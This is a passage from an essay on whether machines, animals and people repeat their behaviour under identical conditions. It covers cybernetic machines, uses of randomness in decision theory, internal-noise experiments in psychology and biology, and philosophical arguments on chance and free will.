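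Ashby took the values for the switch positions from Fisher and Yates's published table of random numbers, so all the deliberate randomness went in when he built the machine. Two homeostats with the same values, starting in the same state and given the same disturbances, would go through the same changes. An introduction printed with Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* describes a higher level of the machine that resets the connections "randomly". The word is fair if it means that the new settings bore no relation to what had gone wrong with the magnets, but the machine did not make a new random choice each time. Ashby's theory didn't require it to, and his 1947 paper on self-organisation expressly left "atomic" indeterminacy out of account.

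Grey Walter, another British cybernetician, built two small robots in 1948 and 1949 that he called tortoises. He named them Elmer and Elsie, from "electromechanical robot, light-sensitive". According to the magazine Cosmonaut, he wanted to show how much a very few brain cells could do if wired together correctly. Much of the variety in the tortoises' behaviour came from their surroundings, so their design did not need a built-in source of chance. A tortoise that steers by light will take a different path if it starts at a different angle, if a wheel slips or if somebody moves a lamp.

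### When a fixed rule is good enough

Chance cannot improve on the best fixed rule if an agent observes everything relevant about its situation, knows the odds and has no opponent. Suppose one action is worth 3 on average and another is worth 5. An agent that takes the better one with probability *q* can expect 3(1 − *q*) + 5*q*, which is never more than 5. In general, the expected value of a random choice is a weighted average of the options' values, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. In a task with several steps, the same reasoning applies to the last step, then to the one before it, and so on back to the start.

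*Why Be Random?* (2021), a paper in the philosophy journal *Mind*, begins from a version of this argument in Bayesian decision theory, where an agent should choose whatever has the highest expected value given its beliefs. Random choice is then acceptable essentially only to break ties, and even then a coin is no better than a fixed rule such as "take the one on the left".

This changes when the machine has an opponent. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin. The first player wins a penny from the second if the coins match, and loses a penny to the second if they don't. If the first player is a deterministic machine, anyone who works out its rule can beat it every time. So can anyone who has an identical copy in the same state, as in MacKay's pair of artefacts, even without understanding how it works. They can feed the copy the same information and see what it does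 next.

If the machine tosses a fair coin to decide what to show, its opponent will win half the rounds on average whatever they do. A biased coin gives less protection. If the machine shows heads 60 per cent of the time, an opponent who always shows tails will win about 60 rounds in every hundred and lose 40, for a profit of about 20 pence. But a machine that tosses a fair coin can't exploit a predictable opponent. Against a player who always shows heads, it only breaks even on average, while a machine that always shows heads wins every round. A pseudo-random generator gives the same protection as a coin as long as the opponent cannot work out the next number.

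### The driver who cannot count exits

Chance can also help when nobody is trying to outwit the agent, if the agent cannot remember what it has done. *The absent minded driver*, an online discussion, describes the standard example, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A man driving home has to leave the motorway at the second of two exits. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0 to him, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

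The driver cannot follow the rule "pass the first exit and take the second", because he never knows which exit he has reached. His only fixed rules are to always leave, which means leaving at the first exit and getting 0, or to always continue, which gets him 1.

Now suppose that at each exit he continues with probability *p*. He will leave at the second exit with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and pass both with probability *p*². His expected result is

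4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This rises as *p* increases from 0 until 4 − 6*p* = 0, and then falls. The best value of *p* is therefore 2/3, which gives him 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. He can achieve this by rolling a die at each exit and leaving only on a 5 or a 6.

The argument about averages doesn't apply here because he has to use the same rule at two places where he needs different actions. A separate roll at each exit makes it possible for him to do different things. One toss before he leaves home would not help, because it would only choose between always leaving and always continuing, and so could not give him an average above 1. (All these figures compare plans made in advance. Whether he has reason to change his plan on reaching an exit is a further puzzle, and decision theorists have argued about it.)

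A better memory would help the driver much more than the die does. If he could mark the dashboard as he passed the first exit, he would get 4 every time. A pseudo-random generator in his head would not be a fair substitute for the die, because it would have to store its place in its sequence, and a driver who could store that could count exits.

*Why Be Random?* gives limited memory as one of only two compelling reasons to randomise. Access to a random device provably helps an agent with finite memory, even one that is otherwise ideal and can work out the best course of action without effort. The other reason, which the paper calls "banal but unassailable", is that an agent unsure what to do should randomise if the best-looking option it knows of involves randomising.

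### Gaines's regulator

In September 1974 the engineer Brian Gaines told a Cybernetics Society conference in London that his colleagues had been wrong to treat randomness mainly as a defect to reduce. *The role of randomness in cybernetic systems* (Gaines, 1974) describes a regulator that has to bring a system into a desired condition and keep it there. The regulator can act on the system, but it receives only a 1 when the system is in the desired condition and a 0 when it is not. In every system considered, some sequence of actions leads to a region where the system will stay in the desired condition if left alone. Gaines wanted a universal regulator, one that would succeed with any such system.

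No deterministic regulator with a finite number of states can do this, as Gaines and E. M. Gold had proved independently in 1971. While the regulator is failing, it receives only 0s. Because it has finitely many states, it must eventually return to one it has already been in, and from then on it repeats the same loop of actions. One can construct a system in which every action except the one the regulator takes would solve the problem at once. Gaines called such a system a "frustration automaton".

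For example, suppose a regulator has two buttons and presses left, right, left, right until it receives a 1. The system it controls begins in condition A, where the right button would solve the problem and the left button leads to condition B. In B, the left button would solve the problem and the right button leads back to A. The regulator therefore presses left in A and right in B forever. A regulator that always pressed left would solve this problem on its second press, but somebody could build another system that would defeat it.

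A regulator that tosses a coin before each press, and stops when it receives a 1, has an even chance of success every time. It needs two presses on average and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of still failing after ten. Gaines showed that a stochastic regulator with just two states can be universal. He explained that such a regulator cannot get stuck in a fruitless loop, because it does not behave consistently while it is failing. However, there is no time by which it is certain to have succeeded.

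Gold had found a deterministic regulator that was also universal, but it might need unlimited memory. With chance, a very simple machine can do the same job. Gaines compared this to levelling a bowl of sand. One could push down the high spots with a fine probe, which would require a map of the surface and a complicated plan, or tap the bowl at random until the sand was level enough.

Pressing buttons at random need not be much slower than following a plan. Gaines's example was a combination lock that Edward Moore had described in 1956. Suppose that such a lock has two buttons and opens after three correct presses in a row, while any wrong press sends it back to the beginning. Random pressing will open it after 14 presses on average. A fixed list of presses that is certain to open it must include all eight possible combinations, which takes at least ten presses even when the combinations overlap.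 Including every combination still does not guarantee success, because the lock may be partway through a sequence when the correct one begins. If the combination is left, left, right, then pressing right, right, left, left, left, right will not open the lock, although the last three presses are correct. The third and fourth presses already count as the first two correct ones, so the fifth is wrong and resets the lock.

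Gaines also described a case in which automata fail because they pass MacKay's test. Several identical automata compete for one resource, and at each moment each either claims it or does not. If only one claims it, that automaton gets it, but if several do, they all fail. Deterministic automata that start in the same state will either all claim it or all hold back, however sophisticated they are, so none will ever get it. If two automata each toss their own coin, there will be exactly one claim half the time. With ten, each claiming with probability 1/10, the chance of a single claim is about 39 per cent in each round. Pseudo-random generators would also work, but only if they had different seeds.

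Gaines considered Ashby's homeostat a "beautiful example" of a machine that changes its behaviour until it stops failing. It is a doubtful example of the need for chance, because its random numbers were fixed in advance. If we treat it as having a finite number of states and ignore stray disturbances, Gaines's result implies that some system could frustrate it. But that system would have to match the order in which the homeostat's switches moved, and with 390,625 combinations, the homeostat is unlikely to encounter such a system by accident.

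### A box with two lamps

MacKay had claimed that indeterminacy would make an artefact more like a person, which depends on how it appears as much as on how it performs. Gaines found that chance can make a simple machine seem cleverer than it is. He and his colleagues built a box with two lamps and a key under each. The task was to press the key under the lamp that was about to light. In fact, pressing either key lit one of the lamps at random, with equal probability.

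Nobody who tried the box recognised that it was random, and most came up with elaborate theories that they felt were "not quite correct". One behavioural scientist played for about half an hour and reached a score of over 20, counting correct guesses minus wrong ones. He announced that he had a good strategy but ought to look for a better one. His score fell, so he returned to the good strategy, but it kept falling. He finally decided that the box was building a model of his strategy and reorganising itself to outwit him.

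Gaines also analysed an observer who always chooses the deterministic machine with the fewest states that fits the results so far. If the results come from a deterministic machine with *M* states, the observer will never need a model with more than *M* states. But if they come from a simple random source like the box, the expected number of states in the model after *N* observations can be at least *N* − log₂*N* − 1. After 1,000 observations, that is about 989 states, so the model is little more than a list of the results.

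He thought designers could use this. People soon dismiss a conversational program that follows simple rules as mechanical, unless it chooses some of its replies at random. He also cited the philosopher Rogers Albritton, who said he would be more inclined to apply human terms to a robot if part of its program were random. This supports MacKay's prediction about how people would respond. But it also makes their response weaker evidence of a mind, since the behavioural scientist saw a plan in the result of a coin toss.

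### Freedom from what?

O. R. Barclay raised a similar difficulty when he objected to MacKay that indeterminacy gives an artefact only freedom from logical constraint. He thought the artefacts were really logical machines, and that any other property people found in them was only the absence of logic. He argued that an artefact can reproduce one aspect of every mental activity, since each has some logical or non-logical content. He thought this made it tempting, but "seriously misleading", to conclude that an artefact could have the equivalent of free will.

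MacKay replied that an artefact could form hypotheses and innovate spontaneously, as well as handle the logical aspects of thinking. He said that in principle it could supply any observable evidence that a human being could.

Barclay seems to be right that the random element itself adds nothing positive. Adding a die to a reasoning machine removes a constraint, and the word machine improves because of its success signals. But he was wrong if he thought that nothing else in such an artefact could be positive. A machine that tries something, registers whether it worked and changes its habits has more than an absence of logic, even if a die chose what it tried. Such a machine is still some way from having free will, and whether chance could ever make a choice free is a separate question.

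The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas considered random elements as part of an argument that no machine could be a complete model of a mind. His paper *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, given as a talk in 1959 and published in 1961, relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. If a system is consistent and strong enough for simple arithmetic, it has a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove the formula, the formula would be false, and a consistent system cannot prove a falsehood of this kind. The formula is therefore unprovable in the system, and so it is true. Lucas thought that every machine corresponds to some formal system, and he concluded that for each consistent machine that can do arithmetic there is a truth that the machine cannot produce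 but a human can see.

Lucas then asked whether a random device would help. A machine might choose between alternatives according to how many radium atoms in a container had decayed in the past half-minute. But he said that the device could choose only between allowable operations. It might pick any number and add it to both sides of an equation, but it must not add one number to one side and a different number to the other. With this restriction, the machine can produce only theorems that its rules already allowed. Chance can affect which of these theorems it proves and in what order, but it cannot make the machine prove Gödel's formula.

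Without the restriction, the machine might print Gödel's formula by luck, but it might just as easily print the formula's negation. Lucas conceded that "we cannot outsmart" a machine to the extent that it acts at random, but thought its performance would not be "a convincing parody of intelligent behaviour".

The word machine does not fit easily into either case. It can print any sequence of words, including false statements, but its training makes some sequences far more likely than others, so it would be more like a fallible speaker than a device for proving theorems. Turing expected machines that learn to be similarly fallible, since learned processes "do not produce a hundred per cent. certainty of result". Lucas answered that people are fallible too but reject their contradictions when they notice them, and that a machine that corrected itself in this way would still be subject to Gödel's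 theorem.

That answer works only if the machine's underlying system is consistent despite its mistakes. Lucas admitted that there is no absolute proof of this, and that at best we can say the machine is consistent "provided we are". If a machine's habits came from a long series of random trials, it would be hard even to identify the system to examine. His critic can therefore accept Gödel's theorem and still doubt that anyone could recognise the Gödel formula as true for a machine as complicated as a person.

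Lucas counted a machine as mechanical whether its parts followed fixed rules or chose at random from a fixed list of operations, and his argument applies to both kinds. Even if he is right, then, determinism is not what makes a machine inferior to a mind. His argument also does not require minds to be unrepeatable. If two identical mathematicians looked at Gödel's formula, he would expect both to see that it was true.

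## Whether people and animals repeat themselves under identical conditions

MacKay left his readers to decide how far two identical people with identical information would act alike. Nobody can test this directly, because no person has an exact copy. Testing one person twice does not solve the problem, since the person may remember the first test, and memory is part of the internal state. The second test would then start from a different state even if the experimenter repeated everything else exactly.

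Experimenters have still come fairly close to identical conditions. Psychologists have repeated pictures that people don't recognise, physiologists have sent the same current many times into a single nerve cell, and biologists have raised genetically identical fish in identical tanks. Behaviour varied in all these experiments, but it is hard to tell how much of the variation was due to chance.

### The same picture twice

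In what psychologists call the double-pass method, a person looks at two patches of random speckle, like the picture on an untuned television, and presses a button to say which one also contains a faint shape. After fifty such pairs, each with new speckle, the experimenter shows the same fifty again in a different order. Every speck is where it was before, but people don't notice the repetition.

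In a typical experiment, people shown the same pair of pictures twice give the same answer only about three times in four, compared with one in two for someone pressing buttons at random. The pictures therefore do not fully determine the answer, and psychologists attribute the inconsistency to *internal noise*. The term covers anything in the person that changes the response when the pictures have not changed, including variation in nerve cell activity, a blink, a sneeze or a slip of the finger.

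The rate of agreement gives an estimate of how large the internal noise is. Suppose that each patch produces a certain strength of evidence in the observer, who picks the patch with more. The speckle adds a random amount to the evidence, and internal noise adds another. On the second showing, the speckle adds the same amount as before but the internal noise is new. Let *s* be the typical size of the internal noise divided by that of the speckle's effect. If both follow the usual bell curve and the shape is too faint to help, the probability of giving the same answer twice is

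1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(1/(1 + *s*²)).

With no internal noise, this is 1. It falls to 2/3 when the internal noise is as large as the speckle's effect, and approaches 1/2 as the noise grows further. A visible shape raises the agreement, so experimenters estimate *s* from both the share of matching answers and the share of correct ones. In 1988 Burgess and Colborne put *s* at about 0.75 for a simple visual task. Later estimates from a wider range of tasks, including sounds, moving dots and natural scenes, average about 1.3. With that much internal noise, someone who is right three-quarters of the time should give matching answers on about 71 per cent of pairs.

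*How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* applies the method to recognising written words and puts the precision of such estimates at 10 to 20 per cent. It also reports that showing the stimuli more than twice gives results in the same range.

The rate of agreement also limits how well anyone could predict the answers from the pictures alone. Suppose a person repeats their answer 75 per cent of the time. They might always give the same answer to half the pairs and answer the other half at random. The best possible prediction would then be right on all of the first half and on half of the second, or 75 per cent of the time. Or they might have a favoured answer to every pair and give it about 85 per cent of the time, since 0.85² + 0.15² is roughly 0.75. Always predicting the favoured answer would then be right about 85 per cent of the time, and no method that used only the pictures could do better.

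Someone who also knew the state of the person's brain might do better. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* combines the double-pass method with recordings of the brain's alpha rhythm, an electrical wave that repeats about ten times a second. The researchers used the 450 milliseconds before the pictures appeared to identify a "good" half of the cycle for each participant. They compared pairs of identical trials that both fell in the good half with pairs in which at least one did not, and concluded that the timing of the rhythm changes the internal noise. Some of what looked like noise therefore depends on a condition that an experimenter can measure, just as the pendulum's puzzling readings depended on its angular velocity. But nobody has yet found a set of measurements that removes all the inconsistency.

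Repetition can also show that some mistakes that look random are not. White and Burge (2024) had three people judge depth in images of real scenes, each answering the same 10,000 trials twice. Mistakes caused by variation among the scenes tend to recur when the same images return, while those caused by internal noise recur much less reliably. The two kinds would have been hard to tell apart from the first set of answers alone.

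The amount of internal noise differs between people too. In a conference poster, *Inconsistent orientation discrimination indicates elevated internal noise in schizophrenia*, Reynoso, Freed and colleagues (2026) report that people with schizophrenia judge orientation less consistently, and mention growing evidence that internal noise increases with age. A stochastic brain could become noisier with age or illness, but so could a deterministic one whose unmeasured states varied more.

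### Choosing again

The double-pass method works because people don't recognise the speckle. A choice between two gambles is harder to repeat under identical conditions, since the person may remember the last choice and want to be consistent, or may have lost money since and become more careful. *Predictable or Not?*, a paper on such choices, reports that people's risk decisions do not necessarily predict their next ones. If someone takes a gamble on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, chance is only one of several explanations.

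The same paper finds a parallel in fruit flies. The biologist Seymour Benzer put flies at one end of a tube with a light at the other. Most ran to the light, but some did not. When he separated the two groups and tested them again, the same percentage of each group ran to the light. *Predictable or Not?* takes this as a sign that each fly may have some freedom, because if its genes and surroundings determined its choice, it would have done the same thing again. But this leaves out the fly's internal state. A fly that stayed behind may have been tired or still unsettled from handling, and may have recovered a few hours later.

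Benzer gave no data for his remark. Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021), in *Collective action or individual choice*, supplied some by putting groups of 80 flies in a maze with one bright arm and one dark arm. About 70 per cent chose the bright arm. Three hours later the researchers retested the flies that had chosen light separately from those that had not, and about 70 per cent of each group chose the bright arm. A day later the second group chose the bright arm less often than the first, although most of its flies did choose it.

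Too few flies had chosen the dark arm to be tested separately, so the researchers added flies that had never left the dark chamber in the middle to the dark group. This could have hidden some of the difference between flies that preferred light and flies that preferred darkness. In another apparatus, they gave each fly five successive choices between walking towards a light and staying put, and then repeated the series. Over the ten choices the flies did differ consistently, and those that had avoided the light most in the first series were more likely to avoid it in the second. Steymans and colleagues found that general traits unrelated to a liking for light contributed to this, so some of the flies that stayed behind may have been less inclined to walk.

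A single retest can easily miss such differences. Suppose half the flies choose light 90 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent of the time, so 70 per cent choose it overall. Each group in a retest contains both kinds of fly, but in different proportions.

| Earlier choices | Share choosing light next time |
|---|---|
| Light once | 76% |
| Dark once | 57% |
| Light five times out of five | 88% |
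| Dark five times out of five | 50% |

An experimenter can tell little about which kind a fly is from one choice, but a good deal from five identical ones. Even then, the experimenter knows only the odds for the next choice. These flies could be choosing at random with a bias toward one option, or they could be deterministic machines whose states change between trials in ways that nobody recorded.

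### One cell and two currents

A single nerve cell is easier to control than a fly or a person. It signals with spikes, electrical pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second. In the living brain the intervals between spikes are highly irregular, so some physiologists concluded that only averages over many cells could carry useful information.

In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) tested whether the irregularity came from the cell itself. They kept thin slices of young rats' brains alive in a dish, used drugs to block most signals from neighbouring cells, and injected current into one cell at a time through an electrode. They recorded from ten cells, repeating each current up to 25 times within about two minutes.

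A cell given a constant current for 0.9 seconds fired about the same number of spikes on each trial, but their timing varied. In the eight cells measured, the time of the first spike typically varied by 0.6 milliseconds from trial to trial and that of the last by 31 milliseconds. Small errors accumulated because any delay to one spike also delayed the next. If twelve successive intervals each vary independently by 9 milliseconds, the time of the final spike will vary by 9 × √12, or about 31 milliseconds.

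Mainen and Sejnowski then added rapid fluctuations to the current, like those that other cells produce in a living brain, and replayed them identically on every trial. The spikes now came at nearly the same moments all the way through. In the best series from each cell, almost all the spikes fell into clusters with a spread of less than a millisecond. Each sharp rise in the current made the cell fire at a definite moment, so timing errors had little chance to build up. Cells still occasionally missed a spike or added one.

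The same cell can therefore look unreliable when the current is steady and precise when it changes. Someone who recorded the irregular spikes without knowing about the fluctuating current might well have attributed them to chance. These cells were in a dish, but Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) later provided evidence that the mechanism that produces spikes is not noisy in living animals either.

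That does not make the brain deterministic. Mainen and Sejnowski had deliberately left out the junctions between cells, called synapses, where other physiologists had found transmission to be unreliable. Even in their slices, some background noise remained. (Their references include a 1952 paper that MacKay wrote with the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, which they cite for the point that a code using the timing of spikes can make better use of nerve connections than one using only their average rate. In the year he proposed his test, MacKay was also studying how exact a nerve cell's signals might be.)

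### Identical fish in identical tanks

The closest living equivalent to MacKay's pair of artefacts may be the Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish. All are female. They need sperm from a related species to start their eggs developing, but their young are genetic copies of the mother. The young are born live and need no parental care, so an experimenter can put each one in its own tank the day it is born.

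Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, raised 31 clonal fish in separate compartments from birth and another 63 in groups for their first one or four weeks. The mothers were sisters from one brood. At seven weeks, the researchers put each fish in a round arena on four different days and measured how far it swam in five minutes. Differences between individuals accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation, and living in a group had no clear effect. Since the isolated fish had nearly the same genes and surroundings, this suggests that something else also makes animals behave differently.

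Biologists call this percentage "repeatability", but it is not repeatability in the sense of doing exactly the same thing again from the same state. It is the variation between individuals as a share of the total:

*V*(between individuals) ÷ [*V*(between individuals) + *V*(within individuals)].

It would be 1 if every fish always swam at its own fixed speed, and 0 if they all had the same long-run average, however erratically they swam from day to day.

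To find out when the differences began, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues photographed 26 of the fish every three seconds during the day for the first ten weeks of life, taking more than 900,000 photographs of each fish (*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, 2022). On the first day, differences between individuals already accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in hourly swimming speed. These differences grew over the following weeks, and a fish's speed in its first week helped predict its speed in its tenth. Neither body size nor the mother's identity explained the differences.

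Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, used more fish and more mothers and reached a different conclusion about the mothers. They tracked 107 young from 13 mothers for four weeks, half of them in water carrying a predator's scent. The scent made the fish swim a little more slowly and spend more time near a refuge, but did not change how much individuals differed from one another. The table breaks down the variation that remained after the researchers accounted for factors such as the scent, the fish's age and the time of day.

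| Source of variation | Swimming speed | Time near refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Which mother the fish had | 66% | 2% |
| Other differences between individuals | 6% | 27% |
| Changes within the same fish | 28% | 71% |

The figure of 66 per cent could plausibly be anything from 37 to 89. Still, most of the variation in speed seems to come from something about the mothers, although they were clones too and had lived in similar conditions. Their own swimming did not predict that of their young. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that the mothers may have passed on different amounts of nourishment or hormones, or different chemical marks on their DNA. The variation in time spent near the refuge hardly depended on the mother, and its causes are still unknown.

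Clones also differ in how they reproduce. Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, counted 2,522 offspring in 152 broods over 280 days and found consistent differences between fish in the number of young per brood and the size of the young.

Mollies with the same genes can still be in different internal states, like machines from the same production line, so their differences in behaviour don't show that they fail MacKay's test or that they are not deterministic. Consistent differences suggest that the fish were in different states. If speed varied only by chance from one hour to the next, the siblings would all have much the same average. A fish that is fast today and still fast in nine weeks must have something lasting in it that makes it fast.

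A random event in the egg might have caused the difference by changing how the fish's brain grew, just as one word typed at random could change the later habits of MacKay's word-printing machine. A slightly warmer corner of the tank could equally have caused it. Bierbach and colleagues list small differences in temperature, smell and food among the possible causes, and Laskowski and colleagues admit that the fish may have had different experiences in the hours between birth and the move to their tanks.

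### A fly with nothing to look at

The fish show lasting differences between individuals, but each animal's behaviour also varies from moment to moment. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, quote a semi-serious "Harvard Law": "Under carefully controlled experimental circumstances, an animal will behave as it damned well pleases." They wanted to know whether this variation was simply noise.

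Researchers glued fruit flies to small copper hooks and suspended each one inside a plain white drum. As the fly beat its wings, an instrument measured how hard it was trying to turn. Nothing it did changed what it saw. Thirteen flies each flew for thirty minutes, and they kept trying to turn suddenly to the left and right. The researchers analysed the times between these attempts.

If a fly had the same small chance of turning at every instant, short waits between turns would be common and long ones very rare. With an average of one turn a second, fewer than one wait in a hundred would last longer than five seconds. The flies had too many long waits to fit this pattern. A random process whose rate also varies at random produced a similar spread of waits, so the researchers looked at the order in which the waits came. They shuffled each fly's waits, which keeps their lengths but removes any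 connection between one wait and the next. Shuffling destroyed structure in the flies' sequences but made no reliable difference to those from the random process, so a fly's earlier turns evidently had some bearing on its later ones.

Finally, they used one part of each record to forecast the rest. Forecasts improved when the method allowed for nonlinear effects, those out of proportion to their causes. Maye and colleagues concluded that the turns come mainly from an unstable process inside the fly's brain, with some noise added, and that this process "may very well be deterministic". The rule 4*x*(1 − *x*) is a simple example of an unstable, deterministic process. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* reanalyses the same flights and also finds that the flies' behaviour was not very random.

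They also suggest why evolution might have favoured this. A male housefly chasing a female copies her turns about 30 milliseconds later. If he could predict them, he could take a shorter path and catch her. Like a player of matching pennies, she benefits from being hard to predict, whether or not her turns involve real chance.

The experiment rules out several kinds of random process, but not all. Maye and colleagues also never returned a fly to an earlier state to see whether it would repeat its turns. They analysed one long record from each fly, which cannot in general show whether the underlying process is deterministic. They do make a testable prediction. Reducing noise should make a fly much easier to predict if its varied behaviour is mostly noise, but only slightly easier if the variety comes from an unstable process.

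### How far down the noise goes

The case against human determinism rests on the claim that people respond differently under the same conditions. The double-pass experiments support this claim if "conditions" means what is on the screen. But the argument also requires the person's internal state to be the same, and no experiment has come close to achieving that. As researchers measured more, they traced some of the variation to causes such as the phase of a brain rhythm, the identity of a mother or a fluctuating current. This is some reason to expect that they will find more such causes, but no reason to think that these will explain all of the variation.

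Whether a person or animal would repeat itself under identical conditions depends largely on how detailed a description of the internal state has to be. Physiologists who call a synapse noisy usually mean that it sometimes passes a signal on and sometimes doesn't, even when the arriving spikes are the same. Much of that noise could come from the jostling of molecules. In classical physics, the positions and velocities of those molecules are part of the internal state, so two brains that matched in all of them would go on matching as long as their inputs did. In quantum physics, as most physicists understand it, even a complete description of the present fixes only the probabilities of some events, so two brains could match in every respect and still behave differently given the same inputs.

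Quantum effects also make the light entering the eye vary. Light arrives in separate particles, and their number varies slightly even when the picture stays the same, so a picture shown twice is never quite the same input.

A little true randomness might average out across millions of nerve cells and never affect what a person does. But if parts of the human brain are as unstable as Maye and colleagues believe the fly's to be, a tiny disturbance could grow until it changed a decision. Then two identical people would eventually act differently, as most people suppose. None of these experiments shows whether this happens, because a deterministic brain with an unmeasured difference in its state could produce the same results.

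The later evidence supports MacKay's remark that physiology gave little reason to think a brain could be predicted far ahead, at least by someone who knows only what the person has seen and done. But a brain could be as unpredictable as a chaotic machine and still repeat itself exactly under identical conditions.

MacKay also answered written questions about the paper from R. J. C. Harris. He said that one cannot analyse a personality without disturbing it, and he suspected that this disturbance "may be irreducible in principle", like quantum uncertainty in atomic physics. If he was right, nobody could confirm that two people were in the same internal state, because finding out would change them. An experimenter who saw them act differently could not tell whether they had been identical to begin with.

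## Whether a choice must be able to come out differently

Philosophers have imagined a perfect version of MacKay's test, in which one person and the whole universe return to the moment before a choice and events run again. This replaces the comparison of two copies, though no experimenter can put a person back into an earlier state. In a deterministic universe, the person would choose the same way every time. Anyone who supposes that human beings would fail MacKay's test must expect some choices to come out differently. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be a sign of freedom or of luck.

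### James walks home twice

In *The Dilemma of Determinism*, William James (1884) used his own walk home as an example. He asked his audience of Harvard divinity students to imagine that he leaves the lecture hall and takes Divinity Avenue. The powers governing the universe then wipe out ten minutes and put him back at the door just as he was. This time he takes Oxford Street, with everything else the same.

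A determinist has to say that one of these two walks was impossible from the beginning of time. James asked which one, since neither street would seem irrational to someone watching and either walk would fit what came before it. He said that if he had taken Oxford Street, determinists would have declared Divinity Avenue impossible with equal confidence.

James knew that many people disliked the idea that a choice might be due to chance, but he thought they had misunderstood the word. Calling an event "chance" means only that nothing earlier guaranteed it. The event may still be sensible and, once it has happened, suit the person's motives perfectly.

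James stipulates that the second street is taken, so his story doesn't show that anyone ever would take it, and he didn't claim that it did. He thought external evidence was "strictly impossible to find", since we cannot learn from what happened whether something else might have happened instead. A determinist can also reply that spectators would be equally unable to say which way a particle in the baker's system will go next, although its exact position determines its direction.

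James wanted real alternatives for a moral reason. He described a recent murder at Brockton, where a man killed his wife because she bored him. He argued that if determinism is true, nothing else could have happened, so anyone who regrets the murder ought to regret the whole universe that required it. James called this pessimism. One could escape it by giving up regret, but people's regrets would then be errors that had to happen, and the world would still contain something that ought not to be there. James also would not accept the remaining way out, which was to say that crimes and regrets are worth having because they deepen our understanding of good and evil.

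The argument is less convincing than the story. People regret that a bridge collapsed without believing that it could have held that load with those bolts. If regret for a murder requires more than this, that is probably because the regret is mixed with blame, and the two sides disagree about whether blame requires real alternatives.

### A thousand replays

Peter van Inwagen, an American philosopher, imagined many more replays in a 2000 paper, "Free Will Remains a Mystery". Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* (2012) quotes the passage. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and nothing determines in advance which she will do. God returns the universe to its state before her choice a thousand times. She lies in some replays and tells the truth in others, and as the replays accumulate, the proportion of lies almost certainly settles towards some value.

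Van Inwagen takes the simplest case, in which the value is about half. After a hundred replays Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times, and after a thousand the figures are 493 and 508. (They add up to 101 and 1,001, presumably because he included the original occasion.) A fair coin tossed a thousand times typically lands within about 16 of an even split, so her record looks like a coin's. He thinks anyone watching would become convinced that the outcome of the next replay was a matter of chance. The original occasion was no different from the replays, so Alice's original choice seems to have been a matter of chance too.

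This is one form of the objection from luck. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, quotes van Inwagen's summary of it. If indeterminism matters to free will, it must be because a free act has to be undetermined. But if an act is undetermined, how the agent acts is a matter of chance, and an agent whose acts are a matter of chance can hardly have free will. Van Inwagen also thinks that determinism rules out free will, yet he is sure that people are free, so he calls free will a mystery.

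Some philosophers reply that the person, not any earlier event, causes a free decision. Van Inwagen answered in 2004 with a second character, Marie, who causes the crucial event in her brain in 30 per cent of the replays and does not in the other 70 per cent. The replays still look like the record of a biased coin. Other philosophers hold that free actions have no cause at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, one of their arguments is that an action with earlier causes cannot have been up to the agent, even if those causes left the result open. It is hard to see how removing the causes would make Marie's record look less like a coin's.

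Van Inwagen assumes that the proportion of replays in which Alice lies would settle at a fixed value. *The replay argument against agential control* (Pruss 2022) treats this as only one of three possible results. The proportion would settle if Alice had the same probability of lying in every replay, but a defender of free will might deny that a free choice has any fixed probability. Peped similarly objects that van Inwagen moves from saying that an act is possible to assigning it a probability. These points weaken the comparison with a coin, but the luck objection does not depend on it. If Alice lies in even one replay and tells the truth in another, nothing about her or the world beforehand explains the difference.

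Shabo reports a more direct criticism from the philosopher Laura Ekstrom, that the meaning of "chance" changes during the argument. A chance event may be one that merely had a probability below 1 beforehand, or one that happened without purpose. Alice's undetermined lie is a chance event in the first sense, but she may still have lied on purpose, to protect a friend. An act without purpose is arguably not free, but the replays do not show that Alice acted without purpose. James made much the same distinction in 1884.

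Shabo tries to restate the objection without the word "chance". A woman called Clara can accept a bet by turning a key. Without her knowledge, scientists have put a device in her head that scrambles the signals in her deliberation and makes her equally likely to turn the key or leave it. The device works only half the time. By coincidence, when it fails, her own undetermined deliberation also gives her an even chance of turning the key. There are therefore four equally likely outcomes:

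| | Clara turns the key | Clara leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Device scrambles her deliberation | 25% | 25% |
| Device fails | 25% | 25% |

Few people would say that what Clara did was up to her when the device was working. Shabo challenges defenders of undetermined free will to explain why it was any more up to her when the device failed, given that everything beforehand would have been the same whether or not she turned the key.

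The two cases obviously differ, because without the device Clara's own thinking set the odds. If she had thought the bet foolish, her chance of accepting it might have been 5 per cent. But Shabo is asking about what happens once the odds are set. Someone who loads a die can change how often it lands on six but can't control whether it does on a particular throw.

### Trying to do both

Robert Kane, the best-known defender of undetermined free will in recent decades, tried to answer this. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) holds that free will requires people to be the ultimate originators of at least some of their own purposes. (A libertarian in this debate believes that free will exists and is incompatible with determinism.) He thinks a person's act can still be free even if it follows entirely from their character, provided they helped to create that character through earlier undetermined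 choices, which he calls "self-forming actions" (Information Philosopher, *Robert Kane*).

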